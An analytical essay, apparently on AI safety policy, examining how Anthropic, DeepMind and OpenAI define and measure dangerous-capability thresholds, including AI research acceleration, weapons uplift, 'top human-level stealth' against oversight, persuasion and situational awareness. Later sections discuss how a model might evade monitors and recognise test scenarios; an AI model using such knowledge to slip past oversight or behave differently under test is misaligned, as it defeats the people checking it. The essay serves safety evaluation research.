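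DeepMind's wording for weapons and cyberattacks describes a result instead of an ability. Its thresholds are the minimum set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm, so a model that could not cause severe harm is below them by definition. They therefore suit an inability argument, but testers still have to work out what the minimum is. Testers face the same difficulty with "sufficient uplift" as with "sufficient situational awareness" in the Gemini safety case. OpenAI's cyber thresholds are easier to turn into tests because they name things a model might do, though people can disagree about which targets are "reasonably hardened".

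OpenAI applies two grades, "high" and "critical", to all of its categories. A high capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a critical one creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. High capabilities require safeguards before release, and critical ones also require them during development. DeepMind dropped the example of a doubling from its threshold for accelerating AI research, which now has no number.

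Anthropic's 2025 policy described dangerous cyber abilities, including finding chains of new flaws and orchestrating large intrusions that are hard to detect. The 2026 policy has no row for them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to belong in such a policy, but he finds the omission odd. Findings by Anthropic's own investigators lend some support to his view. Jackson and colleagues recount that the investigators found a criminal with limited technical skills who, in early 2025, used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. Later that year, the investigators found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI agents carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign.

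Anthropic has considerably changed its threshold for novel weapons. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* set the threshold at a model that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Under the May revision, a model meets the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, the "small number" could be in the hundreds, and the harm need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

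ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that Anthropic called this a clarification and not a substantive change. It seems to be more than a clarification. The lower figure for harm makes the threshold easier to reach, but replacing a world-leading specialist is probably harder than significantly helping a team, so whether the threshold rose or fell overall depends on the model. The new version is still easier to test, because it specifies the team, the task and the baseline.

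The threshold for AI research has gone through more versions. In 2024, Anthropic added one for systems that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025, it split this into the ability to fully automate entry-level research work and the ability to dramatically accelerate progress. The February 2026 version quantified the threshold as the ability to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that "progress" could refer to what AI systems can do or to researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained that it meant what AI systems can do. The difference is large because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress.

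"Double" is also easy to misread when growth compounds. If effective compute normally rises ninefold in a year, two years of progress multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling the rate of progress therefore means an 81-fold rise in one year. Someone who doubled the multiplier instead would set the threshold at an 18-fold rise and declare it crossed much too early.

The July 2026 version dealt with another ambiguity. Suppose progress on some index has been running at 10 points a year. Other sources of progress then weaken, and the rate would fall to 5 without AI, but AI keeps it at 10. Progress is then twice what it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because such a trend might continue without speeding up. The threshold therefore requires the rate of progress the company observes or expects to be at least twice the rate it would expect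 without significant contributions from AI, and also at least twice the fastest rate it has seen without such contributions over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

A company can also cross the threshold if its models could replace its entire research staff at a cost "within a factor of 5". The policy has no similar number for the quality of the work.

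### A biology trial and a staff survey

The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists such a trial for only one of the seven companies it examined, Anthropic. The company gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

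This design specifies the people, the tools, the time and the alternative, which are most of the parts of the threshold sentence. But the task is narrower than the one in the threshold, because writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. The participants came from two contracting firms and had no reason to spend months on the project, whereas a committed attacker might.

Small groups also make a cut-off hard to apply. Suppose the graders had recorded only pass or fail, and that 2 of 10 people passed without the model and 5 of 10 with it, an uplift of 2.5. If one more person had passed without the model and one fewer with it, the uplift would have been 4/3, or about 1.3. If one fewer had passed without it and one more with it, the uplift would have been 6. A company with a cut-off of 3 could have reached either verdict. Rubric scores help because they carry more information than passes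 and fails, but somebody still has to decide what score makes a plan dangerous.

For AI research, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. Anthropic surveyed staff who had used the model, asking whether it had at least a 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in" replacement for a junior employee within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that one respondent had never directly answered that the chance was below 50%, and judged that the risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

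The survey question is more precise than the threshold it was meant to inform, because it specifies a grade of employee, a period and a probability. But a yes-or-no answer at 50% loses much of the information about what the staff believe. If every respondent thought the chance was 40%, the survey would record unanimous agreement that the model was below the level, even though nobody had ruled out that it had reached it. Asking respondents for a probability would avoid this. The respondents also work for the company whose release is at stake. In addition, "drop-in" can mean anything from writing code to supervising an intern.

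### Measuring the share of research done by AI

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models, so it depends on how well those models judge who led a piece of work. It also depends on how much weight the company gives a small bug fix relative to a new training method.

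A share of the work also doesn't translate directly into a pace of progress. Suppose people do a project's tasks one after another, and AI takes over 26% of the work and finishes it instantly. The project then takes 74% of the original time, a speed-up of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. On this simple model, AI would have to do half of the work to double the pace. The real speed-up could be higher, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because people need time to check its output. A threshold stated as a share of work therefore needs separate evidence from one stated as a rate of progress.

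### The dispute over a doubling

The threshold for the pace of AI research is one of the most precise in any company's policy, but it still left room for dispute. In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and thought it more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

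METR had access to the private version. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from that version's figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

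METR then made its own estimate from about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at "well specified tasks" around twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

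On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told American securities regulators that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had stated with some uncertainty that this model did not meet it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true because the policy allows the company to "observe or expect" a doubling. Progress shows up in test results only after the research behind it is finished, so waiting for the results could mean acting too late. But outsiders can't check an expectation as they can a measurement, and the filing does not specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

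The remaining disagreement is mostly about which rate of progress has to double. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to capabilities in aggregate. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy's baseline is the fastest extended progress made without significant help from AI, which could be faster than the average for that period. Anthropic was also fairly confident in August that a speed-up in 2025 had come mainly from causes other than AI. If so, the baseline should include the faster 2025 rate, which is harder to double. Outsiders can't settle any of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

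### Showing that a model has crossed a threshold, and ruling it out

An estimate of 1.3 to 3 leaves open whether the pace has doubled. If *L* and *U* are the lowest and highest plausible values, a threshold *T* has clearly been crossed only when *L* ≥ *T*, and a developer can rule out a crossing only when *U* < *T*. When *T* lies between *L* and *U*, the practical outcome depends on whether the policy requires showing that the threshold has been crossed or ruling that out.

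An inability argument has to show that a model falls short of the threshold. Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* also required this, letting the company keep its lower safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it adopted stronger protections against weapons misuse as a precaution, explaining that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic science backgrounds. It did not claim to have shown that the model would. Under a policy that required proof of danger first, the same evidence would have left the lower safeguards in place.

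Ruling out an ability takes more evidence than showing it. One success proves that a model can do a task at least occasionally, while a failure may only mean that the testers wrote a poor prompt or left out a useful tool. Repeated failures are more convincing, but they only put an upper limit on the success rate. If a model fails all of *n* independent attempts, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 3/*n*. Twenty failures are therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%. If the threshold is one success in 100, the tester needs roughly 300 failures, and the result holds only for the tasks and tools tested. This is a practical reason to include a required success rate in the threshold, since testers can't otherwise work out how many attempts they need.

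Showing that a model is below a threshold gets harder as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that ruling out its threshold for entry-level research work was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, much as crossing would have required. By August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish a model just below the threshold from one far above it.

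### Early-warning levels

A developer can set a threshold for action below the dangerous level so that it doesn't discover a dangerous ability after the fact. Under Anthropic's first policy, tests were supposed to give a warning while the dangerous level was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away.

Such a buffer has to be large enough for the gap between tests. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute and tests can give a warning from 10 units. A company that tests after every fourfold increase might test just below 10 units, find nothing, and test again just below 40. The warning would then come with only a 1.5-fold increase left before the model became dangerous. If the company tested after every eightfold increase, the second test would come at almost 80 units, after the model had become dangerous.

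This arithmetic assumes that testers can predict how abilities grow with compute. In October 2024, Anthropic concluded that testers could not do this confidently enough to specify a buffer, and replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates. It also disclosed that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer.

The other approach is to choose an easier task that a model would have to master first. Someone who can't draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon is unlikely to build one, so success at planning can serve as a warning. Anthropic's 2024 policy turned its threshold for autonomous replication (a model copying itself and keeping itself running) into a "checkpoint" of this kind. When a model reaches a checkpoint, the company tests it further and speeds up its work on safeguards, but the stronger safeguards do not become compulsory. If a warning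 is set too low, every new model will trip it and staff will learn to ignore it.

Anthropic also treats a model's skill at AI research as an early sign of other threats, because a model that can speed up AI research could bring them on very quickly. The July 2026 policy suggests that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier than this one and easier to measure. These would have helped in the autumn, when the company took about three months to go from "less than a factor of 2" to declaring the threshold crossed.

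### A cyber threshold broken down into tests

The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues shows how to turn a broad threshold into tasks that a tester can run. They first divide cyber risk into conventional attacks, which people can list from experience, and novel ones. For the conventional attacks, they write risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a technical non-expert finds and exploits vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure.

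| Part of the threshold | How the template fills it |
|---|---|
| Who gets help | A technical non-expert |
| Task | Finding or exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure |
| Proxy for the task | Separate sets of capture-the-flag exercises for finding and for exploiting |
| Tools | One of several test settings: the model working automatically, the model with a person overseeing it, or people working with its help |
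| Comparison and amount | Performance as good as that of the next tier of attacker, a cybersecurity apprentice |
| Reliability | Left to the design of each test |

The template measures uplift in tiers of attacker. These tiers have a clear meaning for network defenders, and testers don't have to decide whether a twofold or a fivefold improvement is "significant". But the measure misses any improvement that stops short of the next tier. If a non-expert scores 40 alone and 70 with the model, and an apprentice scores 75, the model passes, even though it has closed most of the gap. Closely spaced tiers reduce this problem, if testers can measure people accurately enough to tell the tiers apart.

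A developer who starts with the least skilled attackers can miss a danger. Experts may get more from a model than novices do, because they know what to ask and can spot mistakes. In an example from METR's comparison, OpenAI found that two of its early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, could help experts plan how to produce known biological threats, while a later system was only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. A developer who follows the template should therefore add at least one risk model with a skilled attacker.

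Novel attacks can't be broken down in this way, since nobody can write a test for an attack nobody has thought of. The template relies instead on monitoring after release, a commitment to revise the safety case if something new appears, and the ability to respond effectively. That can work for a model that people use through the developer's servers. A developer can't take back a model it has released for anyone to download, so Goemans and colleagues think the original analysis needs to look further ahead in that case.

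The template's main example is now largely outdated as an inability claim. In the extortion campaign of early 2025, someone with limited skills did what would once have taken a capable team, and models have improved a great deal since. A developer today would probably have to set the threshold at a higher tier of attacker or base its argument on its safeguards. The breakdown is useful either way, because safeguards also have to work against a particular attacker with particular tools.

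## What "top human-level" means and how to measure it

The cyber template compares a model with the next tier of attacker. DeepMind's threshold for stealth also compares a model with people, but "top human-level" doesn't specify which people, or where the top begins. Testers may struggle to find such people. A percentile of human skill may also be the wrong measure for a system that works faster than any employee and can run as thousands of copies.

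### Four readings of the phrase

| Reading | People at or above that level |
|---|---|
| The best person alive | One |
| The top 1% of adults | Almost 60 million |
| The top 1% of a profession with a million members | 10,000 |
| The best of those tested | One, from a group of any size |

The two middle readings, the top 1% of adults and the top 1% of a trade, sound alike but can set very different thresholds. Suppose a country has 50 million adults, and 500,000 of them work in a trade where every member is better at the work than anyone outside it. The top 1% of adults is then the whole trade, including its least competent member. The top 1% of the trade is 5,000 people, or one adult in 10,000.

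Testers can observe only the best performer among the people they test, and some baselines use the average score instead. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience and set its expert baseline at their mean score. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures judgement in designing AI experiments, recruited 24 experienced researchers, had at least two attempt each task, and set its baseline at the best attempt. A model that just beats the *ABC-Bench* baseline is better than an average expert. The *TasteVal* baseline is stricter, but if only two experts drawn at random from their field attempt a task, the better one is on average at the 67th percentile of that field. Neither baseline is close to the top 1% of experts.

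### What a definition has to fix

A usable definition specifies the reference population, the percentile, the task, the time and tools allowed, and how to count repeated attempts.

DeepMind argues from how well companies oversee their staff, which suggests that the reference population should be employees with access to a company's systems. Spies may be better at hiding things than these employees, and the general public may be worse, but DeepMind's argument isn't about either group.

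The choice of task matters because people who are good at one kind of concealment may be poor at another. DeepMind used five stealth tests, but according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, at least one measured persuasion and influence more than stealth. A model's percentile for its average score across the five tests could therefore differ a lot from its percentile on any one test.

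The time and tools people are given can change the result as much as the choice of people. ABC-Bench gave its biologists up to five hours per task and no AI help. TasteVal also barred its experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results, but it gave them the same AI coding assistant the models had, because it was testing their judgement rather than their programming.

A model's percentile among humans can depend on how its results from repeated attempts are combined. In *ALE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark built from programming contests, OpenAI's o4-mini-high ranked in the top 11.8% of human competitors by contest rating but only in the top 22.3% by average performance. Its results were spread differently from those of people with similar ratings, so a single percentile could not show how it compared with them.

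For stealth, consistency matters more than the best attempt, because a saboteur cannot undo being noticed the way a programmer can discard a bad solution. Someone with a 99% chance of escaping notice each day has an 8% chance of getting through a 250-day working year unnoticed. At 99.9%, the chance is 78%. A test that lasts an afternoon would hardly distinguish the two.

A complete definition might read: "A model has top human-level stealth if, on its first attempt at each listed task, with standard staff tools and an eight-hour limit, it avoids detection at least as often as an engineer at the 99th percentile of those working at large technology companies." Testers could apply this definition, but its details are invented and a developer would have to defend each of them.

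### The percentile scale in *Levels of AGI*

DeepMind researchers had already published a scale that the safety case could have used. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes grades for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The grades also apply to single skills.

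| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Top human-level" could mean Expert or Exceptional on this scale, or a level just short of Superhuman. Naming one of these grades would have fixed the percentile, but not the rest of the definition. The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so testers would compare a model's written English only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This works because fluency is fairly easy to recognise. It's much less clear which adults count as skilled in stealth, since nearly everyone has hidden something at some time.

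Morris and colleagues also left open whether people should have tools during the comparison, and suggested the answer may depend on the task. In their example, the useful comparison for a self-driving car is a person whose car has modern driver assistance, since that is what the self-driving car would replace.

Percentiles also become hard to use near the top, where large differences in rarity take up very little of the scale. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a logarithmic scale based on the share of the world's population that could do a task. If each level is ten times rarer than the last, a task that one person in 100 can do is at level 2, one person in a million is level 6, and only the best person alive is about level 10. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so the paper uses language models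 to extrapolate from existing results. Those results come mostly from school and reasoning tests, and there are no comparable ones for stealth.

### How many people a baseline needs

Very skilled people are rare, so small groups usually contain none. If testers choose 10 people at random from a population, the chance that at least one of them is in its top 1% is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.6%. To have a 95% chance, they need 299 people.

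| Level | Random draws needed for a 95% chance of including one such person |
|---|---|
| Top 10% | 29 |
| Top 1% | 299 |
| Top 0.1% | 2,995 |

Even a sample of 299 people would include only about three from the top 1%, too few to show where the top 1% begins. Testers would also have to identify those three from their scores, which partly reflect luck.

A small baseline group weakens DeepMind's argument less than some others, because DeepMind needs to show only that its model is below the top. If a model does worse than the best of 10 randomly chosen people, it is probably not in the top 1%, since there is a 90% chance that none of the 10 are in the top 1% themselves. But if the model beats all 10, testers can be 95% confident only that it is above the 74th percentile, so it could be as good as a fairly good employee or the best one in the world. A small random baseline may therefore be enough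 to show that a weak model is below the top, but it stops being useful as models improve.

Luck can undermine even the first result. On a short task, one of 10 ordinary people may match a top performer's usual score, and a model with top-level skill could then score lower. DeepMind acknowledged that its human baselines were few and noisy. An inability argument also fails if the people had better tools or clearer instructions than the model, because the model may have lost for reasons unrelated to skill.

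Recruiting known experts makes top performers more common in the sample. If a fifth of the recruits are in the top 1% of the population, 14 people are enough for a 95% chance of including at least one. But testers don't know the real share, so they can't work out the best recruit's percentile. Qualifications are also weak evidence of skill. ABC-Bench checked its biologists' CVs, which can show that someone has a doctorate but not that she is better than other people who have one.

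Top human-level stealth is also hard to measure because the people best at hiding misconduct have no public record of it. If evaluators recruited known embezzlers as experts, they would get only those who were caught. They could instead hire professional security testers, whose job is to get past a client's defences with permission, but these people may be better than almost any employee at some tasks and have no experience of others.

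### Guidance on human baselines

Researchers who write about AI testing agree that many human baselines are poor. According to Romero and colleagues, a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues found widespread faults, including small samples or convenience samples, people and models answering different questions, and results reported without any measure of uncertainty. A claim that a model is "human-level" can therefore depend on which test the researchers chose and which people were available to take it.

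DeepMind has since published stricter advice than its own safety case followed. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) recommends a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. People and models should do the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. Testers should then report the percentage of the sample that the model outperforms, with an uncertainty estimate.

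Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile to describe a system that can match almost anyone in the sample. They considered a stronger test, matching the best score in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They also warn that even a very representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability. Their sample suits a general measure of intelligence, but for DeepMind's oversight argument, 100 engineers would be more useful than 1,000 representative adults, because few of the adults could do the tasks.

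The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a guide for outside testers. The guide tells them to define precisely what they are measuring before they start, and says that human baselines should be statistically robust. But it covers only tests that a computer can grade, and leaves out detailed advice on AI agents and on comparisons that need expert judgement, both of which a stealth test is likely to need.

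*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, what qualifications and resources they had, and how the developer recruited them. If a developer summarises the people's scores differently from the model's, for example by using the people's best score and the model's average, it has to justify the choice. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. These requirements would apply equally well to tests of stealth. They would tell readers what "expert" meant, though they would not improve a weak baseline.

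### AI against champion debaters

Persuasion is easier to compare because competitions and professional records help researchers find skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people took part in almost 19,000 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

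In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of 10 British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a non-political chat. The persuasive conversations had a median length of 14 minutes. Participants then rated their agreement again. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion, relative to the non-political chat, and how many more points the AI models moved it.

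| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of the humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which positions to argue, had three weeks' notice and did an average of eight hours of paid research. The best could win £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to the AI. The tournament players were roughly the top 10% of 1,154 people who had competed over four rounds. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and half of them had held at least about 10,000 such conversations in their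 careers.

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could have been chance.

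These results most directly support the reading "best of those tested". The table compares averages, so a few exceptional people could have beaten the AI. But Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments, and the highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Their method pulls individual estimates towards the group average because most people had too few conversations for a reliable score. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so that chance could produce.

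The study also gives some support to the "top 1%" readings. People within each group differed little in persuasiveness, and the researchers calculated that a new person from any of the groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating the AI. That figure assumes skill follows a bell curve, which may not be true of very rare talents. The tournament helps here, because a group of 1,154 almost certainly includes somebody from the top 1% of the population it represents. But the study can't show that AI is more persuasive than the best person alive. Hackenburg and colleagues limit their conclusion to the people they tested, and note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better.

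The time allowed mattered more than the choice of people. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. So the same models were well above elite debaters or level with them depending on the test conditions. A safety case should measure capability under deployment conditions, where nobody is likely to slow the model to human speed.

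The human persuaders could not paste in text or type while waiting for a reply, which may have slowed them. This matters because speed seems to explain most of the AI's lead. The participants were also strangers to the persuaders, and all the conversations were in writing.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The AI raised donations by an average of 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised them by 7 pence. When the researchers asked again about the policy positions five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on a new donation.

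### DeepMind's argument from oversight

Even a good measurement of "top human-level stealth" would not show that it is the right threshold. DeepMind based the threshold on a comparison with the oversight of its own staff. Barrett and colleagues identify three premises behind this comparison and think DeepMind has established none of them. DeepMind had already listed many of these objections.

| Premise | Objection | Raised by |
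|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people | Organisations with ordinary oversight have suffered severe harm | Reviewers |
| | DeepMind supplies no formal threat modelling, case studies or data | Reviewers |
| Companies will oversee AI at least as closely as staff | Oversight may be weaker for AI, especially if people have to review large amounts of its code | DeepMind |
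| | Companies may choose weaker oversight for economic reasons | DeepMind |
| AI is like people in the ways that matter for oversight | A model may act too fast for people to follow | DeepMind |
| | AI agents may have more opportunities to cause harm | DeepMind |
| | A model may have another skill, such as coding, at a level its overseers can't understand | DeepMind |
| | Many copies of a model may fail in the same way at once | Reviewers |

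The reviewers cite past failures at CrowdStrike, Knight Capital and Société Générale. Only the Société Générale case involved deliberate concealment, so it is the most relevant to stealth. The reviewers say none of the three required top human-level covert behaviour. That is plausible, but nobody has measured where a trader who hid his positions for more than a year would rank among traders, so the example can't settle where the threshold should be.

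The lack of data is a more serious problem for the first premise. A company that has never suffered severe sabotage may have excellent oversight, or it may have had few employees who wanted to sabotage it. Even if 20 typical employees had tried and all had failed, DeepMind could be 95% confident only that oversight stops at least 86% of such people. The calculation is the same as for a model that fails 20 tests in a row. Showing with the same confidence that oversight stops at least 99% would take about 300 failed attempts in a row. No company is likely to have such a record, and a company couldn't be sure it had noticed every successful attempt.

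The second premise is partly under DeepMind's control, because a company can decide how closely to oversee its models, but keeping to that decision is difficult. Human attention is unlikely to grow as fast as the amount of work AI produces, and Barrett and colleagues expect people to check a model less carefully as they come to trust it. Reviewers also get tired, work under time pressure and tend to accept an automated system's output.

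One objection to the third premise is that a model has more opportunities, which would matter a great deal if attempts were independent. If oversight catches 99% of attempts, one attempt has a 1% chance of success, but 299 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. This assumes that the attempts continue after the first one is caught. If the company stops every copy of the model as soon as it catches one, the chance of success stays close to 1% when the attempts come one at a time. Oversight of AI has a potential advantage here, because catching one copy of a model provides much more evidence about the other copies than catching one employee provides about other employees. This advantage depends on people reacting faster than the other copies can act, so the objection about speed is harder to answer.

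The strongest objection to using a human percentile at all is that a model can have superhuman skill in a narrow area. A person with a great talent for hiding things usually has ordinary abilities otherwise, and oversight designed for people can assume this. A model may combine mediocre stealth with coding skill that no reviewer can match, and would then need less stealth than a person to cause the same harm. Persuasion may be another such skill. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed human decisions 35–56% of the time without detection, according to the reviewers, and the experiments with debaters suggest that AI can be more persuasive than skilled people. The stealth a model needs therefore depends on its other abilities, so no single percentile of human stealth can be right for every model.

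### Lowering the threshold or strengthening the oversight claim

The first of the two fixes that Barrett and colleagues proposed is to lower the threshold. If DeepMind lowered it to the median employee, for example, it would have to claim only that oversight stops the less skilled half of those who might try, which is much easier to believe. The baseline would also need fewer people. With 10 randomly chosen employees, there is a 98% chance that the median for all employees lies between the second-lowest and second-highest scores, though that range may be wide.

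With a lower threshold, however, the tests would have to show more. The reviewers thought DeepMind's results gave only weak support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth in deployment, and the same results would be even weaker evidence that it is less stealthy than an ordinary employee. A lower threshold also doesn't help against a model whose other skills make stealth unnecessary.

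If DeepMind strengthened the oversight claim instead, the reviewers would want evidence of how well human reviewers and automated monitors perform in realistic tests against an adversary. They would also want evidence that the layers of oversight are independent, so that one mistake doesn't disable several at once. They suggest tying the claim to a specific environment with named oversight mechanisms, so that the safety case applies only where those mechanisms are in place. This would address the worry that a company might later switch to cheaper oversight, because the safety case would then no longer apply.

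With such evidence, DeepMind might not need a human percentile. It could define the threshold as the skill needed to get past the named mechanisms more than once in 1,000 attempts, and measure that skill by having people play the part of a misaligned model. This would address the safety case more directly, because the case is about whether the model can get past the oversight it will face, not how it ranks among people. It would also require a lot of testing, because showing a success rate that low takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

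The argument would then rely openly on control as well as inability, so it would hold only while oversight stayed as good as it was during the tests. The reviewers doubt that oversight would stay that good, because AI may help write the code, monitors and logging systems that later oversee AI. Any such change in oversight would require new tests, even if the model stayed the same.

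## What "basic situational awareness" means and how to test for it

DeepMind's argument needs only one of its two branches, so it could still hold despite the problems with "top human-level stealth" if Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the situational awareness that severe harm requires. But "basic situational awareness" is just as hard to define. The term covers three abilities, and "basic" doesn't set a level for any of them. Most of DeepMind's eleven tests measure whether a model notices that it has to edit a configuration file. They also leave out much of the memory and background information that a model might have in deployment. These additions can make the whole system far more situationally aware than the model alone.

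### Knowing, using and seeking

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* says that DeepMind's paper divides situational awareness into three parts: knowing facts about language models and their deployment, using those facts to achieve something, and seeking new information. Suppose a coding agent's long jobs keep stopping after ten minutes. The agent may know that operators often limit how long agents can run. It uses that knowledge if it splits a job into nine-minute pieces, and it seeks new information if it searches the settings for the exact limit.

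A model can have one of these abilities without the others. A chatbot with no tools may know a lot about how companies monitor language models but have no way to find out which company is running it. An agent may search every folder it can reach without realising that the log it has just opened records its own actions.

Google DeepMind's policy documents use a shorter definition. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes situational awareness as the "ability to work out and use relevant details of its deployment setting", and Google's April 2026 framework replaces "work out" with "discover". Neither version mentions general facts about language models, though a model that has learned from its training data how companies usually oversee AI could make good guesses about its own overseers.

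Other researchers use the term more loosely. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes it as a model's ability to understand its own nature and context, which covers only what the model knows. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a benchmark of 15 cognitive functions, counts causal inference as part of situational awareness and tests it with questions about causes and effects in an article. A model could answer those without knowing that it is a model. A benchmark score for "situational awareness" may therefore reveal little about the ability in DeepMind's safety case.

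### Consciousness, agency and recognising a test

*AwarenessBench* follows cognitive science in defining awareness as the capacity to represent and use information about a target. Situational awareness in this sense does not imply consciousness. A phone that dims its screen when the battery runs low meets the definition in a very simple way, and few people would call it conscious. Testers can therefore check whether a model represents and uses information about who reads its output without deciding whether it is conscious.

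General agency, the ability to carry out a task over many steps, is also different from situational awareness. An agent can fix a bug in a large program without being aware of where it is running, and a chatbot that correctly explains how its developer trained it may be unable to act on that information. The two are hard to separate in practice because testers often infer a model's situational awareness from its actions.

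Evaluation awareness means correctly recognising that a scenario is a test, which is only one fact about a model's situation. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* cites a 2025 finding by Needham and colleagues that models' judgements of whether a scenario was authentic correlated strongly with people's. Signs of a test included jargon from AI testing, a tool for submitting answers and unusually formal conversation. A model could notice these signs without knowing anything about the company that will deploy it.

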